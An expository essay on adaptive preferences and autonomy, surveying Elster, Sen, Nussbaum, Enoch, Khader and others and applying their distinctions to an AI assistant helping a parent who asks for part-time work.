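# Causal reasoning about the origins of user preferences, and why current models only approximate it

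## What does it mean to ask where a preference came from?

A person has a preference when they would rather have one thing than another. Economists, political philosophers and designers of artificial intelligence all use people's preferences as a guide to what is good for them, or at least to what they want done on their behalf. Upbringing, experience, money, law and custom all help to produce preferences, but people seldom say which of these causes lay behind a preference, and they may not know. To ask where a preference came from is to ask about these causes, and in particular whether the person would still hold it if their circumstances had been different. The question is most pressing for people who have had few options, because a modest wish looks the same from outside whether or not poverty or custom has reduced it.

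A parent tells an AI assistant that she prefers part-time work near home and asks for help finding it. For years, there has been no childcare in her area that she could afford. Several histories could explain her request. Perhaps she always wanted short hours, turned down a full-time job before her child was born, and would stay part-time even if a free nursery opened next door. Perhaps she wants a full-time job as much as ever, but has worked out that nursery fees would use up her wages. Or perhaps she once wanted a full-time career, slowly stopped wanting it as it remained impossible year after year, and would now turn down a place at the free nursery.

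If a parent who asks for part-time work has always wanted short hours, the assistant should simply search the local part-time vacancies. If childcare fees are the obstacle, it should first ask one more question, because a subsidy she has not heard of, or an employer with its own nursery, might let her take the job she wants. The hard case is a parent who once wanted a full-time job but no longer does. Telling her about a subsidy would not change what she wants, and a list of full-time jobs would suggest that the assistant had ignored her. Yet it is uncomfortable to treat her request the same as one from someone who never wanted anything else. Whether the assistant owes her more than a job search is partly a question of values, and it arises only once someone has a decent guess at which of these histories is hers.

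The parent types a *stated preference*, which is what a person says they want or would choose. Her employment record would supply a *revealed preference*, which is inferred from what a person actually chose. Both are hard to interpret without knowing her *choice set*, the options she could have taken. Employers may have advertised full-time jobs, but a job she can take only by leaving a small child alone is not in the set. It is excluded by a *structural constraint*, a limit on a person's options set by law, prices, institutions or social norms rather than by their own decisions. Someone who takes part-time work under that limit while still wanting the full-time job is making a *constrained choice*. An *adaptive preference* is one that formed or changed because other options were out of reach, so that the person would now decline them even if offered. The parent may take the same part-time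 job in all these cases, and her employment record would then be the same.

### Why economists and philosophers stopped taking preferences as given

Economists had reasons for not asking about origins. The economist Amartya Sen, in *The Standard of Living*, a pair of lectures from 1985, quotes Arthur Pigou's method for comparing a person's real income in two periods, which assumes that tastes are fixed and then checks which goods the person wants more. Paul Samuelson's approach dropped even the distinction between wanting and choosing. As the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes it in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, a chapter of her book *Women and Human Development* (2000), it treats a preference as whatever the chosen action reveals. This was attractive because purchases, unlike wishes, can be observed. Nussbaum replies that we have to interpret a person's choices before we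 can say whether they are even consistent, and that we need some idea of the person's aims to do so. The parent's part-time job might express a liking for short hours over long ones, or for some wage over none.

The social theorist Jon Elster illustrated the difficulty with La Fontaine's fable of a starving fox who sees ripe grapes, cannot reach them, and declares them too green. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) used the fable against utilitarianism, here the view that an arrangement is just to the extent that it satisfies people's wants. By that measure, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so because he is convinced he cannot have them, so Elster argues that it is hard to justify the arrangement by pointing to his preferences.

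The fable of the fox and the grapes is a slightly poor fit for the idea of adaptive preferences, as Richard Holton points out in a preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book. A fox who calls ripe grapes sour has a false belief about them, but a fox with an adaptive preference could know that the grapes are sweet and still have stopped wanting them. This difference matters in practice for an assistant, because information can correct a false belief but may have no effect on a changed desire. Holton also distinguishes the fox from the Stoic or the Buddhist, who deliberately trains desires to fit the world, whereas the fox's desires are changed by a causal process working "behind his back".

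Holton draws two objections to utilitarianism from Elster's case of the fox and the grapes. The first is that if desires adapted to anything whatever, every policy would satisfy them, so the instruction to satisfy desires would give no reason to choose one policy over another. This is a point of logic, but it has full force only where adaptation is complete. The second is that the fox would have been better off with the grapes, however well he coped without them. This is an intuition, and a determined utilitarian can reject it.

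Sen, who was concerned with poverty, argued in the 1985 lectures that badly treated people "come to lack the courage to desire" things that luckier people want with easy confidence. A person may still value something but not let herself want it, because she has little hope of getting it and fears disappointment. Desires are therefore still evidence of what people value, but they are biased, especially in comparisons between the comfortable and the deprived. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen (1987) added that severe inequalities often last "by making allies out of the deprived", who come to accept the unequal order as legitimate, so it is a serious error to treat a lack of protest as a sign that there is nothing to protest about.

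One of Sen's cases is a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. Nussbaum reports that 45.6% of widowers rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows tended to be especially deprived in health and nutrition. Sen reads the gap as quiet acceptance of a bad fate. That is plausible, but the survey asked about health, not wants. A widow who felt ill might also have thought it useless or improper to tell an official, so the answers alone can't show whether widows had grown used to poor health or were reluctant to report it.

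Nussbaum describes talking with severely malnourished women in a desert area outside Mahabubnagar, in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government consciousness-raising programme arrived, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they pressed the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor, and kept flies off their food. When Nussbaum asked what had changed most, they said, "We are cleaner now," and they would not have chosen to go back. Unlike the fox, these women had not given up something they once wanted, because they had never known another way to live. Elster's account, as Nussbaum reads it, covers only desires that a person had and then lost, while Sen's also includes lifelong habituation.

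Nussbaum also thinks that Elster condemns too much. Children who wish they could fly like birds give up the wish, and are probably better off. She herself gave up a childhood wish to be the best opera singer in the world. These changes have the same structure as the fable, but hardly anyone would want to reverse them. She thinks the Andhra Pradesh case is different because the women had learned to do without more important things. People have a right to health and nourishment, but not to operatic fame. If she is right, a full causal history of a preference would not be enough to decide whether to distrust it. That would also take a view about which goods matter, and critics of this kind of feminism ask what entitles anyone to tell women that their own wishes are wrong. Philosophers also disagree about which histories make a preference less a person's own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia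 of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, some hold that even a woman who stays in an abusive relationship may do so autonomously if she has reflected on it critically enough.

### Four causal terms

Elster, Sen and Nussbaum all make causal claims. The lack of childcare is a cause of the parent's preference for short hours if she would have been less likely to form that preference with childcare within reach and the rest of her situation unchanged. If she wanted short hours before the child was born and never wavered, the lack of childcare had no effect on her preference, even if it lasted for years.

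An *intervention* is a change that someone makes to one condition from outside, to see what follows. Suppose the town council hands out free nursery places by lottery. Winners and losers will be much alike on average, so if the winners later want longer working hours than the losers, the places are the likely reason. We could not conclude the same from comparing parents who have childcare with parents who do not, because parents who are already keen on full-time work search harder for a nursery.

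A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened to the same person if some past condition had been different. For example, would a parent who is asking for part-time work today still be asking for it if she had been able to afford childcare from the start? What she would do if childcare became affordable now is a separate question, and it can have a different answer.

| The parent's past | Would she take a full-time job if childcare became affordable today? | Would she want one today if childcare had always been affordable? |
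|---|---|---|
| She has always wanted short hours | No | No |
| Fees keep her out of the full-time work she wants | Yes | Yes |
| Her wish for a career faded because it was out of reach | No | Yes |
| She stayed at home for lack of childcare, and discovered that she loves the afternoons with her child | No | Probably yes |

Someone could check the middle column by making her the offer, but the right-hand column can't be checked directly because she has lived only one past. The council's lottery would help a little, but it measures the average effect of childcare on parents, and the effect on her may be different.

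In the bottom row, the parent who discovered something at home gives the same pair of answers as the parent who lost heart, and the lack of childcare is a cause in both stories. Yet most people would call the first learning and the second resignation, and Nussbaum notes that Elster also separates adaptation from changes that come from learning and experience. The two stories differ in how the constraint led to the preference. In one it did so through months of afternoons with the child, and in the other through repeated disappointment. A yes-or-no answer about the alternative past cannot separate these routes, but a formal causal model can set out each one.

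A *confounder* is a factor that influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect. Imagine a town where most people believe that mothers of young children belong at home. The council opens few nurseries because few voters ask for them, and girls grow up expecting to work short hours, if they work at all. Even if the supply of nurseries had no effect on what anyone wanted, a researcher who compared this town with others would find that scarce childcare and a preference for part-time work go together, because the local belief causes both. The lack of nurseries would then not explain the mothers' preferences, but other circumstances still might, because custom can limit people's options just as prices can.

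The programme in Andhra Pradesh was an intervention in this sense, but it introduced information, encouragement and the prospect that officials might respond all at once. Nussbaum describes no similar village without the programme. The women's contentment could change, but it is less clear whether ignorance, hopelessness or habit had sustained it.

### Why AI raises the question

Developers now build preferences into AI systems at two points. In training, people compare or rate a system's outputs, and the system learns to produce what they favour. *Justice After Identity* (2026) credits Christiano and colleagues (2017) with showing that such feedback could teach difficult tasks even when nobody could easily specify the desired behaviour. In use, the system takes direction from the user's requests. The parent's request for part-time work is a preference of this second kind, but the answer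 she gets also depends on what the raters liked.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, written at the AI company DeepMind, Gabriel (2020) considered several things an AI system might align with, including instructions, intentions and revealed preferences. Inferring a person's goals from behaviour is hard because the same behaviour could be the best way to pursue many different goals. Even a correct inference would not be enough, because people prefer things that harm them and have preferences about how others should live. Gabriel's remaining objection, for which he quotes Sen, is that people's preferences adapt to their circumstances. People who have had little opportunity or hope may want less than others do, and a system that responds to their preferences could act on data that "reflects entrenched discrimination".

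Gabriel then considers fixing this by having the system do what the user would want if they were rational and fully informed. That would help the parent who has not heard of the subsidy, but not the parent whose ambition faded, who may know all about the nursery, reason faultlessly and still say no.

The warning that preferences adapt to circumstances has not changed the field's habits much. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) find that most approaches to alignment still treat preferences as fixed targets, despite a long line of feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes what people want from work and care. They add that AI systems now help shape these preferences too. *Justice After Identity* comes close to Sen's 1985 position that preferences are evidence and not the final standard, and *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026)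 rejects aggregated human preferences as a target altogether. But the general warning is little help with a particular user. An assistant that discounted every modest wish from someone on a low income would insult a parent who has always wanted short hours, and it could not tell from her request alone whether her wish had adapted to her circumstances.

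## How does an adapted preference differ from a sensible choice among poor options?

At least five histories could explain the parent's request for part-time work near home. They lead to different predictions about what she would do if childcare in her area became free tomorrow.

| What lies behind the request | What she would do if childcare became free tomorrow |
|---|---|
| She is making a constrained choice: she wants a full-time job, but nursery fees would use up her wages | Look for a full-time job |
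| She is mistaken about her options: she thinks no local employer would take on a parent full-time, when several would | Go on asking for part-time work until someone corrects her |
| Her preference adapted: she once wanted a full-time career, and stopped wanting it while it was out of reach | Go on asking for part-time work, even with all the facts |
| She would have wanted short hours in any circumstances | Go on asking for part-time work, even with all the facts |
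| Her words do not match what she wants: she would like a full-time job, but a disapproving mother-in-law is sitting beside her | Perhaps still say "part-time" in company, and apply for full-time jobs in private |

Offering free childcare is a good way to identify a constrained choice, but it works less well for the other histories. A parent who is wrong about local employers needs information more than a nursery place, and a parent with her mother-in-law beside her needs somewhere private to talk. A parent whose preference adapted and one who always wanted short hours will both turn the offer down. A parent can also have more than one of these histories. Fees may have kept her out of full-time work at first, and by now she may only half want it.

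Even her response to the offer can be misleading. Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, describes several psychological changes that critics of adaptive preferences tend not to distinguish. One is learned helplessness, in which people find that nothing they do improves their situation and stop acting on wishes they still have. Such a parent might leave the nursery's letter unopened while still longing for a full-time job. Other people work up a dislike of what they cannot have, and dwell on its defects whenever they think of it. Breakey suspects that Elster mainly had this in mind, and notes that people easily drop the dislike once the thing becomes available. A parent might therefore say sincerely that offices are miserable places, then apply to work in one the week the nursery opens. Her answer the week before would have suggested an adaptive preference,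 but an adaptive preference would have survived the offer.

### A preference over what?

Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, argues that many standard examples of adaptive preference are not clearly examples at all, because nobody has said what the person prefers the chosen option to. A teenager might most want to be a great composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. If she learns that she lacks the talent to compose and goes into philosophy, her preference for philosophy over law hasn't changed. Her preference for philosophy is adaptive in an interesting sense only if she now ranks it above music, so that she would choose it even if she could become a great composer.

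"I'd prefer part-time work" leaves out the comparison in the same way. If the parent means she prefers a part-time job to no job, or to a full-time job that costs her most of her wages, her preference may be the same as it was before the child was born. An assistant would need to know how she ranks part-time work against full-time work with good childcare, an option she has never had.

Enoch also distinguishes a change in what someone wants from a change in what they must give up to get it. The would-be composer might discover that a life in music would ruin her friendships, and give it up without thinking any less of music. She would still prefer to compose if her friendships would survive it. The parent may have made a similar calculation. Suppose a full-time job would pay her £1,900 a month but require a nursery that charges £1,400, while a part-time job pays £800 and requires no nursery.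 Full-time work would leave her with £500, which is £300 less than part-time work would. She can turn down the full-time job without any change in her tastes. If the nursery were free, full-time work would leave her £1,100 better off than part-time work, and she might well take it.

The line between obstacles and tastes is often less clear than it looks when the obstacle is money. Suppose guilt keeps her from taking the job, because everyone she grew up with thinks mothers should be home by three. She might see the guilt as an obstacle, and say she would love the job if she could do it without feeling dreadful. Or she might agree that mothers should be home by then, in which case the guilt is part of her preference. Enoch admits that clear cases of adaptation will be harder to find than people have thought, and that any proposed case may be open to dispute.

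False beliefs complicate the question further. Holton distinguished the fox's being mistaken about the grapes from his no longer wanting them. Enoch accepts the distinction but thinks it too quick to call the fox's belief a simple mistake. The fox has no evidence that the grapes are sour and believes it because they are out of reach, so the belief is itself a kind of adaptation. Enoch contrasts him with a low-paid Walmart employee who believes that America offers unlimited opportunity, although no one in the family has ever gone to college, and votes accordingly. Enoch is unsure whether anything has adapted in this case. The parent could likewise believe that nurseries are bad for small children because she read it somewhere, or because it makes the lack of a nursery easier to bear. Good evidence might change her mind in the first case but not in the second.

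Enoch applies these distinctions to a case from John Stuart Mill. In 1859, Mill condemned Mormon polygamy but held that the state should not stop it by force, since it was "voluntary on the part of the women concerned in it". Enoch objects that Mill treats this as settling the question. A woman who agrees to become a man's third wife may prefer that to staying unmarried among Mormons, which could be rational and involve no adaptation. She may prefer an equal marriage in a different kind of society but find that leaving would require too great a sacrifice. Her preference is plausibly adaptive only if she prefers polygamy even to an equal marriage that she could have without that sacrifice. Mill saw part of this when he remarked that women who learn to think of marriage as the one necessary thing will often prefer being one of several wives to being no wife at all. His remark covers two separate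 influences of custom, which teaches women to want a husband and also limits the husbands they can have.

The difference has practical consequences. If polygamy is the best option a woman has, banning it without improving her other options takes away the little she had, which Enoch calls adding insult to injury. Enoch also warns that it will be very hard to tell whether a real woman has an adapted preference or is choosing sensibly among poor options, and that the prying needed to find out may be morally unacceptable.

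Being content with a situation doesn't show that a person's preferences have adapted to it. Enoch cites the philosopher Peter Railton on people who have had a colostomy, an operation after which waste leaves the body through an opening in the abdomen into a bag. Patients with a permanent bag are happier than they had expected, and happier than patients with a temporary one, yet they would still prefer to live without it. A parent who is cheerful about her part-time job may likewise have got used to it while still preferring something else.

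### Bargains under pressure

The philosopher Serene Khader has argued that outsiders often mistake choices among bad options for damaged preferences. Her 2011 book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, aims to correct people who try to help poor and oppressed women in the global South. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, one common mistake is "psychologizing the structural", which means treating a choice as a person's considered preference when she was making the best of a bad situation. Another is overlooking a trade-off that someone has forced on her. Khader's example is a woman who risks HIV infection rather than anger her husband. She doesn't want unprotected sex, and she may value herself perfectly well, but she depends on him for income and physical safety. Helpers can also mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for a failure to live well.

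Khader also argues that people with adaptive preferences fail to want what is good for them in some parts of their lives but insist on it in others. One meek choice is therefore not enough to infer a meek character. This doesn't show that bargains are more common than adaptation, and some cases could be either. Enoch, drawing on reports that Khader collected, describes women in conservative communities, perhaps in South Asia, who go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. Such a woman might want her husband to have the food, or she might want both to eat properly and to keep her place in the household, and have found that she can't do both.

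Yet Khader still calls some of these bargains adaptive preferences. She defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with a basically flourishing life, that formed in conditions unfavourable to such a life, and that the person might give up after scrutinising it and living in better conditions. She avoids saying that the bad conditions caused the preference, because she does not want to portray the women as mere victims. The reviewer objects that if a woman has chosen rationally and nothing is wrong with her preferences, we should call this a choice made under bad conditions. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* makes a similar objection, using the case of a mother who cannot feed her daughter and sees marriage to a financially secure man as the girl's best chance of survival. The paper would reserve the term "adaptive preference" for a person's psychological traits.

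The objection seems right for anyone asking where a preference came from. Khader's definition groups the mother who dreads the wedding with a mother who has come to think it ideal, although only the second would still want it if she had enough food. But Khader was writing for people who have to decide whether and how to help, and both families need food.

### Deliberate character planning

If the parent's preference really has changed, she may have changed it deliberately. Perhaps she noticed that checking the vacancies at her old firm made her miserable, decided to stop, and tried to get interested in things she could do with a free afternoon. Elster calls deliberately shaping one's desires in this way *character planning*. He thinks it is compatible with autonomy, but that adaptation, which happens without the person noticing, is not. A parent whose preference changed in either way would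 now turn down the nursery place.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, shows that Elster draws this intuitive contrast in several ways that do not match. Elster calls adaptation a "purely causal process", but planning has causes too. He says that adaptation is unconscious, but so are the processes that make us hungry or sleepy, and those don't make us less free. He also says that drives shape adaptive preferences, whereas preferences about one's own preferences guide character planning. Colburn replies with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a wife wants to be obedient and so unconsciously suppresses her wish not to wash the dishes. A preference about her own preferences causes this change, but she did not plan it.

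Colburn instead proposes that adaptation involves *covert influence*, an explanation of the preference that the person must be unaware of, not one she merely happens not to know. The fox could hardly go on calling the grapes sour once he saw that he did so only because he couldn't reach them, whereas learning what causes hunger doesn't make anyone less hungry. This account fits the fox better than the parent. She might say without embarrassment that she stopped wanting a career because there was no childcare, and that she still doesn't want one. If she could have known this all along, the influence was not covert, and Colburn would have no complaint about her autonomy on that ground, even though the lack of childcare caused her preference.

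Breakey doubts that there is a sharp boundary here. Telling yourself to grow up, or burning an old lover's photographs, falls between a Stoic's lifelong training and a change in preferences that nobody notices. People who do these things know roughly what they are doing, and Breakey sees no reason to deny that they are acting autonomously.

### Is adaptation a fault at all?

The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing. His test, as Breakey quotes it, is whether a person would endorse the preference if she examined it. She need not have acquired it autonomously, as long as she could autonomously keep it. Breakey supports this with the case of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. Amy is now free of them and loves the game. Stopping her from playing because of how she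 came to like it would only harm her again.

There are also good reasons to give up hopeless wishes. Breakey draws on the Stoics and Epicureans, who held that people who want what they cannot get will suffer disappointment, worry about things outside their control, and neglect wishes they could satisfy. The parent may be happier for having stopped wanting the career. *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2018) adds that an experience can change people so much that what they adapted to becomes better for them than what they gave up. Whether a preference is good or bad for someone can then depend on the time in her life from which it is judged.

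Enoch agrees that adapting is often useful, and sometimes a means of survival, but thinks it is still irrational in one respect. If someone offered you a fortune to believe that the number of stars is even, you would have a reason to get yourself to believe it, but no evidence that it was true. Similarly, the pain of wanting to be a composer is a reason to stop wanting it, but it does not make composing any less worthwhile. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) makes a similar argument about a car buyer with a long commute, who cares more about fuel efficiency than about an elegant interior. If the efficient car is unavailable, the buyer can sensibly take the elegant one, but has no reason to start caring more about interiors, because the commute is still just as long.

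This gives a principled way to distinguish two parents who would both turn down the nursery place. One came to love the afternoons with her child, and so learned something about the life she now prefers. The other lost heart, having learned only that she could not have the other life. Enoch concedes that philosophers dispute whether the benefits of having an attitude are always the wrong kind of reason for it, so the charge of irrationality may not always hold.

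Bruckner can accept all of this, since a preference with a poor origin can still pass his test. The more serious difficulty is that the circumstances that shaped a preference can also shape the person's judgment of it. Enoch imagines a woman who goes hungry for her husband's sake and wholeheartedly approves of her wish to do so. It seems she would pass a test of endorsement unless the test also required her to reflect without the influence of the customs that taught her to approve.

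Dale Dorsey's *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) goes further and argues that philosophers should pay less attention to adaptation. Dorsey thinks that when an adaptive preference is troubling, something other than the adaptation explains why. Nussbaum's lost wish to be an opera singer fits this view well, since nobody minds that she adapted. The hungry woman's case fits too, since it alarms us because of her hunger.

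*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* replies that some adaptive preferences do contain an error, the same one the buyer makes in re-rating the cars. That may be right, but a composer who talks herself out of loving music makes the same error, and hardly anyone would think it a serious problem. The error seems too slight to explain our alarm about the hungry woman, so Dorsey's position is stronger on this point. Enoch partly agrees with him. On Enoch's view, adaptation alone does not create an *autonomy deficit*, a respect in which a preference is less than fully the person's own, and only adaptive preferences that injustice helped to cause have one.

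Distinguishing adapted preferences from constrained choices can help predict behavior even if it settles no moral question. Suppose a town council opens a free nursery. If local parents have been making constrained choices, they will queue on the first morning. If their preferences have adapted, the nursery may stay half empty, and the council would be wrong to conclude that parents would never have wanted one.

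## Which causal histories make a preference less free?

A parent who stopped wanting a career because she could not get childcare has a preference with an outside cause. So does a parent who likes part-time work because her own mother worked short hours and the house was always cheerful. As Enoch points out, if an outside cause were enough to make a preference unfree, no preference would be free, because every preference has one. Anyone who thinks that some histories make a preference less free therefore needs a standard for telling which ones do.

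The standard must not be too strict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), any plausible account of basic autonomy has to count most adults as autonomous unless they have a debilitating disorder or live under oppression. Their legal responsibility, political standing and protection from interference all depend on this status.

Enoch tests the candidates on the woman in a conservative community who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can overeat. Suppose she would do this even if she could eat properly without losing anyone's respect. Suppose also that she approves of wanting this, and finds no wish to rebel however hard she looks. Enoch thinks her wholehearted approval makes her less autonomous. Many people will share that reaction, but justifying it is surprisingly hard.

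### The last word and one's own values

Enoch separates two values that are both called autonomy. A person has *sovereignty* over a matter if she has the last word on it. She has *non-alienation* to the extent that her own values and deep commitments determine what happens. The two usually go together, but a friend who hides a weak-willed smoker's cigarettes takes away some of his sovereignty while bringing his life closer to what he values. *How nudging upsets autonomy* applies this distinction to nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. It argues that a nudge can leave both values intact but still break the link between them, because the person may live by her values, but not as a result of having had the last word.

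The woman who starves herself has sovereignty over what she eats. Nobody else decides it for her, and refusing to take her word for what she wants would be an attack on that sovereignty. If she lacks something, it is what Enoch calls non-alienation. He means that her commitment is not really hers, so living by it lacks the value that living by one's own commitments usually has. This can be true even though she plainly does not feel alienated. The competing standards are attempts to define what makes a commitment really hers.

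### Approval from within

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt looked for the answer in the structure of a person's desires. People have desires about the world, such as wanting a cigarette, and desires about their desires, such as wishing they didn't want one. On Frankfurt's account, a person acts autonomously when she wholeheartedly wants to be moved by the desire that moves her. A smoker who hates his craving fails this test, which seems right, but the woman who starves herself easily passes it because she fully endorses her desire not to eat.

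Frankfurt's test has the same problem as Bruckner's test of endorsement, because the same customs can produce both a wish and the approval of it. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, describes a gay man in a deeply religious community who comes to prefer relationships with women because relationships with men are closed to him. The community also limits what kind of person he can be, so he may come to prefer being someone with that preference, and then to prefer preferring it. Checking each desire against a higher one never reaches a desire safe from the same pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on feminist views of autonomy gives the more fanciful example of a hypnotist who implants both a desire and the approval of it.

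A follower of Frankfurt could accept all this. If nothing in the woman objects to going hungry, then her hunger does not thwart any self, and her situation is bad for some other reason, such as the damage to her health. Enoch finds this reply depressing because it implies that oppression stops threatening a person's autonomy once it succeeds so completely that nothing in her objects. This implication makes Frankfurt's view less appealing but doesn't show that it contradicts itself, and Enoch says only that we should avoid the implication if there is a better standard.

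John Christman, another philosopher of autonomy, also considered how a person came to have a desire. Under his original test, quoted in *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 2020), a person is autonomous in having a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to the process, or would not have resisted it if she had attended. In a later version, she must not be alienated from the desire when she reflects on how it arose, meaning she neither judges it negatively nor recoils from it.

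The woman could be shown a film of her childhood, in which her mother serves the boys first, slaps her for taking a second piece of bread and praises her for leaving half her rice. If the film horrified her, she would fail Christman's test, however much she had approved of her preference that morning. Christman's test improves on Frankfurt's, which does not involve the past. But she might instead feel grateful and say that this was how her mother made her a good wife, in which case she would pass.

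The philosopher Paul Benson makes a similar objection with the case of a successful eighteen-year-old student who feels bad about herself for not having "the right look" and spends a great deal of time and money on her hair and cosmetics. She has absorbed the fashion industry's norms so deeply that she probably would not have resisted them even if she had noticed it happening. Christman does add that the reflection must itself be free of distorting factors, but it is hard to say which factors distort it. If growing up in a place where women eat last counts as a distortion, the woman raised there fails the test, but only because we have already decided that her upbringing was the wrong kind of cause, which is what the test was supposed to determine.

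Colburn thinks that adaptation involves covert influence, and he offers a way to identify bad causes without judging anyone's upbringing. He defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. To decide for herself, a person must be disposed to endorse her values on reflection, and that reflection must be independent. Independence can't mean freedom from all influence, so Colburn looks for what hypnosis, subliminal messages and similar techniques have in common.

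He borrows an example in which a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. In the interval, people queue for ice cream, thinking how nice it would be. An onlooker who knew about the flashes would explain the queue without mentioning the customers' reasons. If the customers found out, they might lose the desire or decide that they had good reasons of their own for wanting ice cream. Either way, the flashes would no longer explain what they wanted, because the flashes can explain a sincere preference only while the person is unaware of them.

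Enoch's case doesn't include enough detail to settle whether the woman who starves herself passes Colburn's test. She may believe that her husband needs three times as much food as she does only because the belief makes her hunger easier to bear. She would then fail the test, since she could hardly go on believing this once she saw why she believed it. But if she knows that her mother and aunts trained her to go without, and is proud of it, she passes. Colburn leaves open whether independence requires more than the absence of covert influence, so he could agree that something else is wrong, but he does not say what.

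### Judging the wish or the alternatives

Other philosophers look at what the woman wants. On *strong substantive* accounts, some preferences cannot be autonomous because of their content. Thomas Hill, for example, discusses a wife who wears what her husband likes, moves to a new city for his job and hardly forms any interests of her own. He sees her lack of autonomy as a failure to respect herself as a moral equal. Someone who starves so that others can overeat would presumably fail in the same way, and we could tell without knowing how she was raised.

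Enoch thinks that this gives the right verdict for the wrong reason. A wife might eat just as little purely out of love for her husband, in a place where nobody expects women to go short. That would not be ideal, but it is hard to see why the choice would not be hers. Pettigrew makes a similar point with Virginia Woolf's Angel in the House, who took the leg if there was chicken and sat in the draught if there was one. If a man with a balanced upbringing in a fairly equal society did the same after some thought, we might find him strange but almost admirable. Enoch also considers the reverse case, in which someone uses unjust means to replace a person's bad preference with a good one. The content of the new preference is fine, but the preference still isn't the person's own. Critics often complain that these accounts confuse governing oneself with governing oneself well.

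Rosa Terlazzo applies the value judgment to the person's alternatives instead. On her account, someone can autonomously prefer almost anything, including a life that looks grim to outsiders, as long as she had other worthwhile options within reach when she developed the preference. The loving wife's preference is therefore autonomous if she had a real chance to live differently, but the preference of the woman in the conservative community is not if every woman she knew went hungry or lived in disgrace.

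Terlazzo and Enoch would agree about many cases, but not all. The people of a remote island may come to love fishing because the island offers no other way to live. If nobody has wronged them, their lack of alternatives counts against the preference on Terlazzo's account but not on Enoch's. A girl with a dozen good careers open to her may lose interest in music because a jealous teacher lies to her about her talent. Enoch would say that her preference for another career is less than fully autonomous, despite her worthwhile alternatives.

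Marina Oshana's account relies even less on the person's psychology. She holds that Hill's deferential wife lacks autonomy because she is subservient, whether or not she wants to be. This may be right about the wife's life, but it does not help to distinguish preferences by their origins.

### When injustice shapes a preference

Enoch proposes that a preference is less than fully autonomous if unjust conditions that violate the person's own rights shaped it in the appropriate way. The woman's preference has this defect because the social order that taught her to go hungry routinely wronged her. The fox's preference does not, because it was nobody's fault that he could not reach the grapes. It would have the defect if the grapes had been rightfully his and within his reach, and someone had taken them away.

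Enoch argues that someone who acts on a preference caused by injustice is more like a pawn in another person's game than the author of her own life. He admits that he has no deeper analysis to support this metaphor, but he still prefers the proposal to a list of corrupting causes such as coercion and manipulation. It is not clear that anyone coerced or manipulated the woman, and coercion is hard to define without first saying what people are entitled to. A list would also not explain what its entries have in common.

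He allows that an autonomy deficit may have sources other than injustice. Suppose years of hardship have taught a man to want very little. If the hardship was an injustice to him, his preference has a deficit. If it was bad luck, the preference may still have one, because he might hate having become so easy to satisfy. But if nobody wronged him and he is at peace with his modest wishes, there may be no deficit.

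An injustice in a preference's causal history does not by itself make the preference less free. Enoch imagines being kidnapped and kept for years in a room with little but a piano. He comes to love playing, and still loves it after his release. The kidnapping helped cause this preference, but the preference seems to be fully his. Enoch argues that an injustice makes a preference less free only if the shaping of the preference was sensitive to the fact that the conditions were unjust, and the injustice of the kidnapping has little to do with how he came to love the piano. He concedes that this is not entirely clear, and relies partly on the thought that often "we know a deviant causal chain when we see it".

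Taken strictly, the explanation fits his other examples poorly. The fox whose grapes Aesop stole would also have lost interest if they had hung too high, as in the original fable. He is reacting to the grapes being out of reach, not to the theft. A better distinction may be that the pianist found something worth loving, while the fox learned nothing new about grapes. On this reading, a parent who came to love the afternoons with her child is like the pianist, even if the lack of childcare was a serious injustice, and a parent who lost heart is more like the fox.

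It also matters whether the injustice made a difference. Suppose the woman who starves herself is deeply religious, and her devotion alone would have led her to fast just as severely. Enoch is inclined to think that a preference can still be autonomous when injustice and something else would each have been enough to produce it.

Most real cases are less clear-cut, and Enoch treats autonomy as a matter of degree. A preference is less autonomous if the injustice behind it was more serious, or if that injustice did more to shape it relative to other influences. A more serious injustice can have less influence. For example, a law that bars women from a profession is a worse injustice than a careers adviser's sneer, but the sneer may have had more to do with why one particular girl gave up.

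An autonomy deficit need not be permanent, because a person can later make a preference her own by endorsing it. Enoch suggests that she may have to understand what was wrong with its origin and still keep it. Amy, the tennis player, may have done this by continuing to play once she was free of her parents. But the woman who starves herself also endorses her preference, so Enoch needs a reason not to count her endorsement. He suggests that the motives behind an endorsement must not have an autonomy deficit themselves. If the same customs taught her both to go hungry and to admire women who do, her approval would not make the preference her own. An observer would then have to trace the history of her approval as well as her preference.

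### Objections to the injustice standard

Pettigrew argues that oppression can also produce preferences that seem perfectly free. He describes a gay man in a severely homophobic society who has always liked to solve his problems alone. The man cannot stop street attacks or police intimidation by himself, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists. Over time he comes to value working with them so much that he would choose it even if he could end the oppression alone. His preference is adaptive and oppression led to it, but Pettigrew hesitates to call it non-autonomous.

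Pettigrew's other example is a society that lets boys do as they please, because it believes men are naturally wise, but corrects girls when they are selfish, cruel or violent. This treatment is unjust to the girls, but it leads them to grow up with sounder values than the boys.

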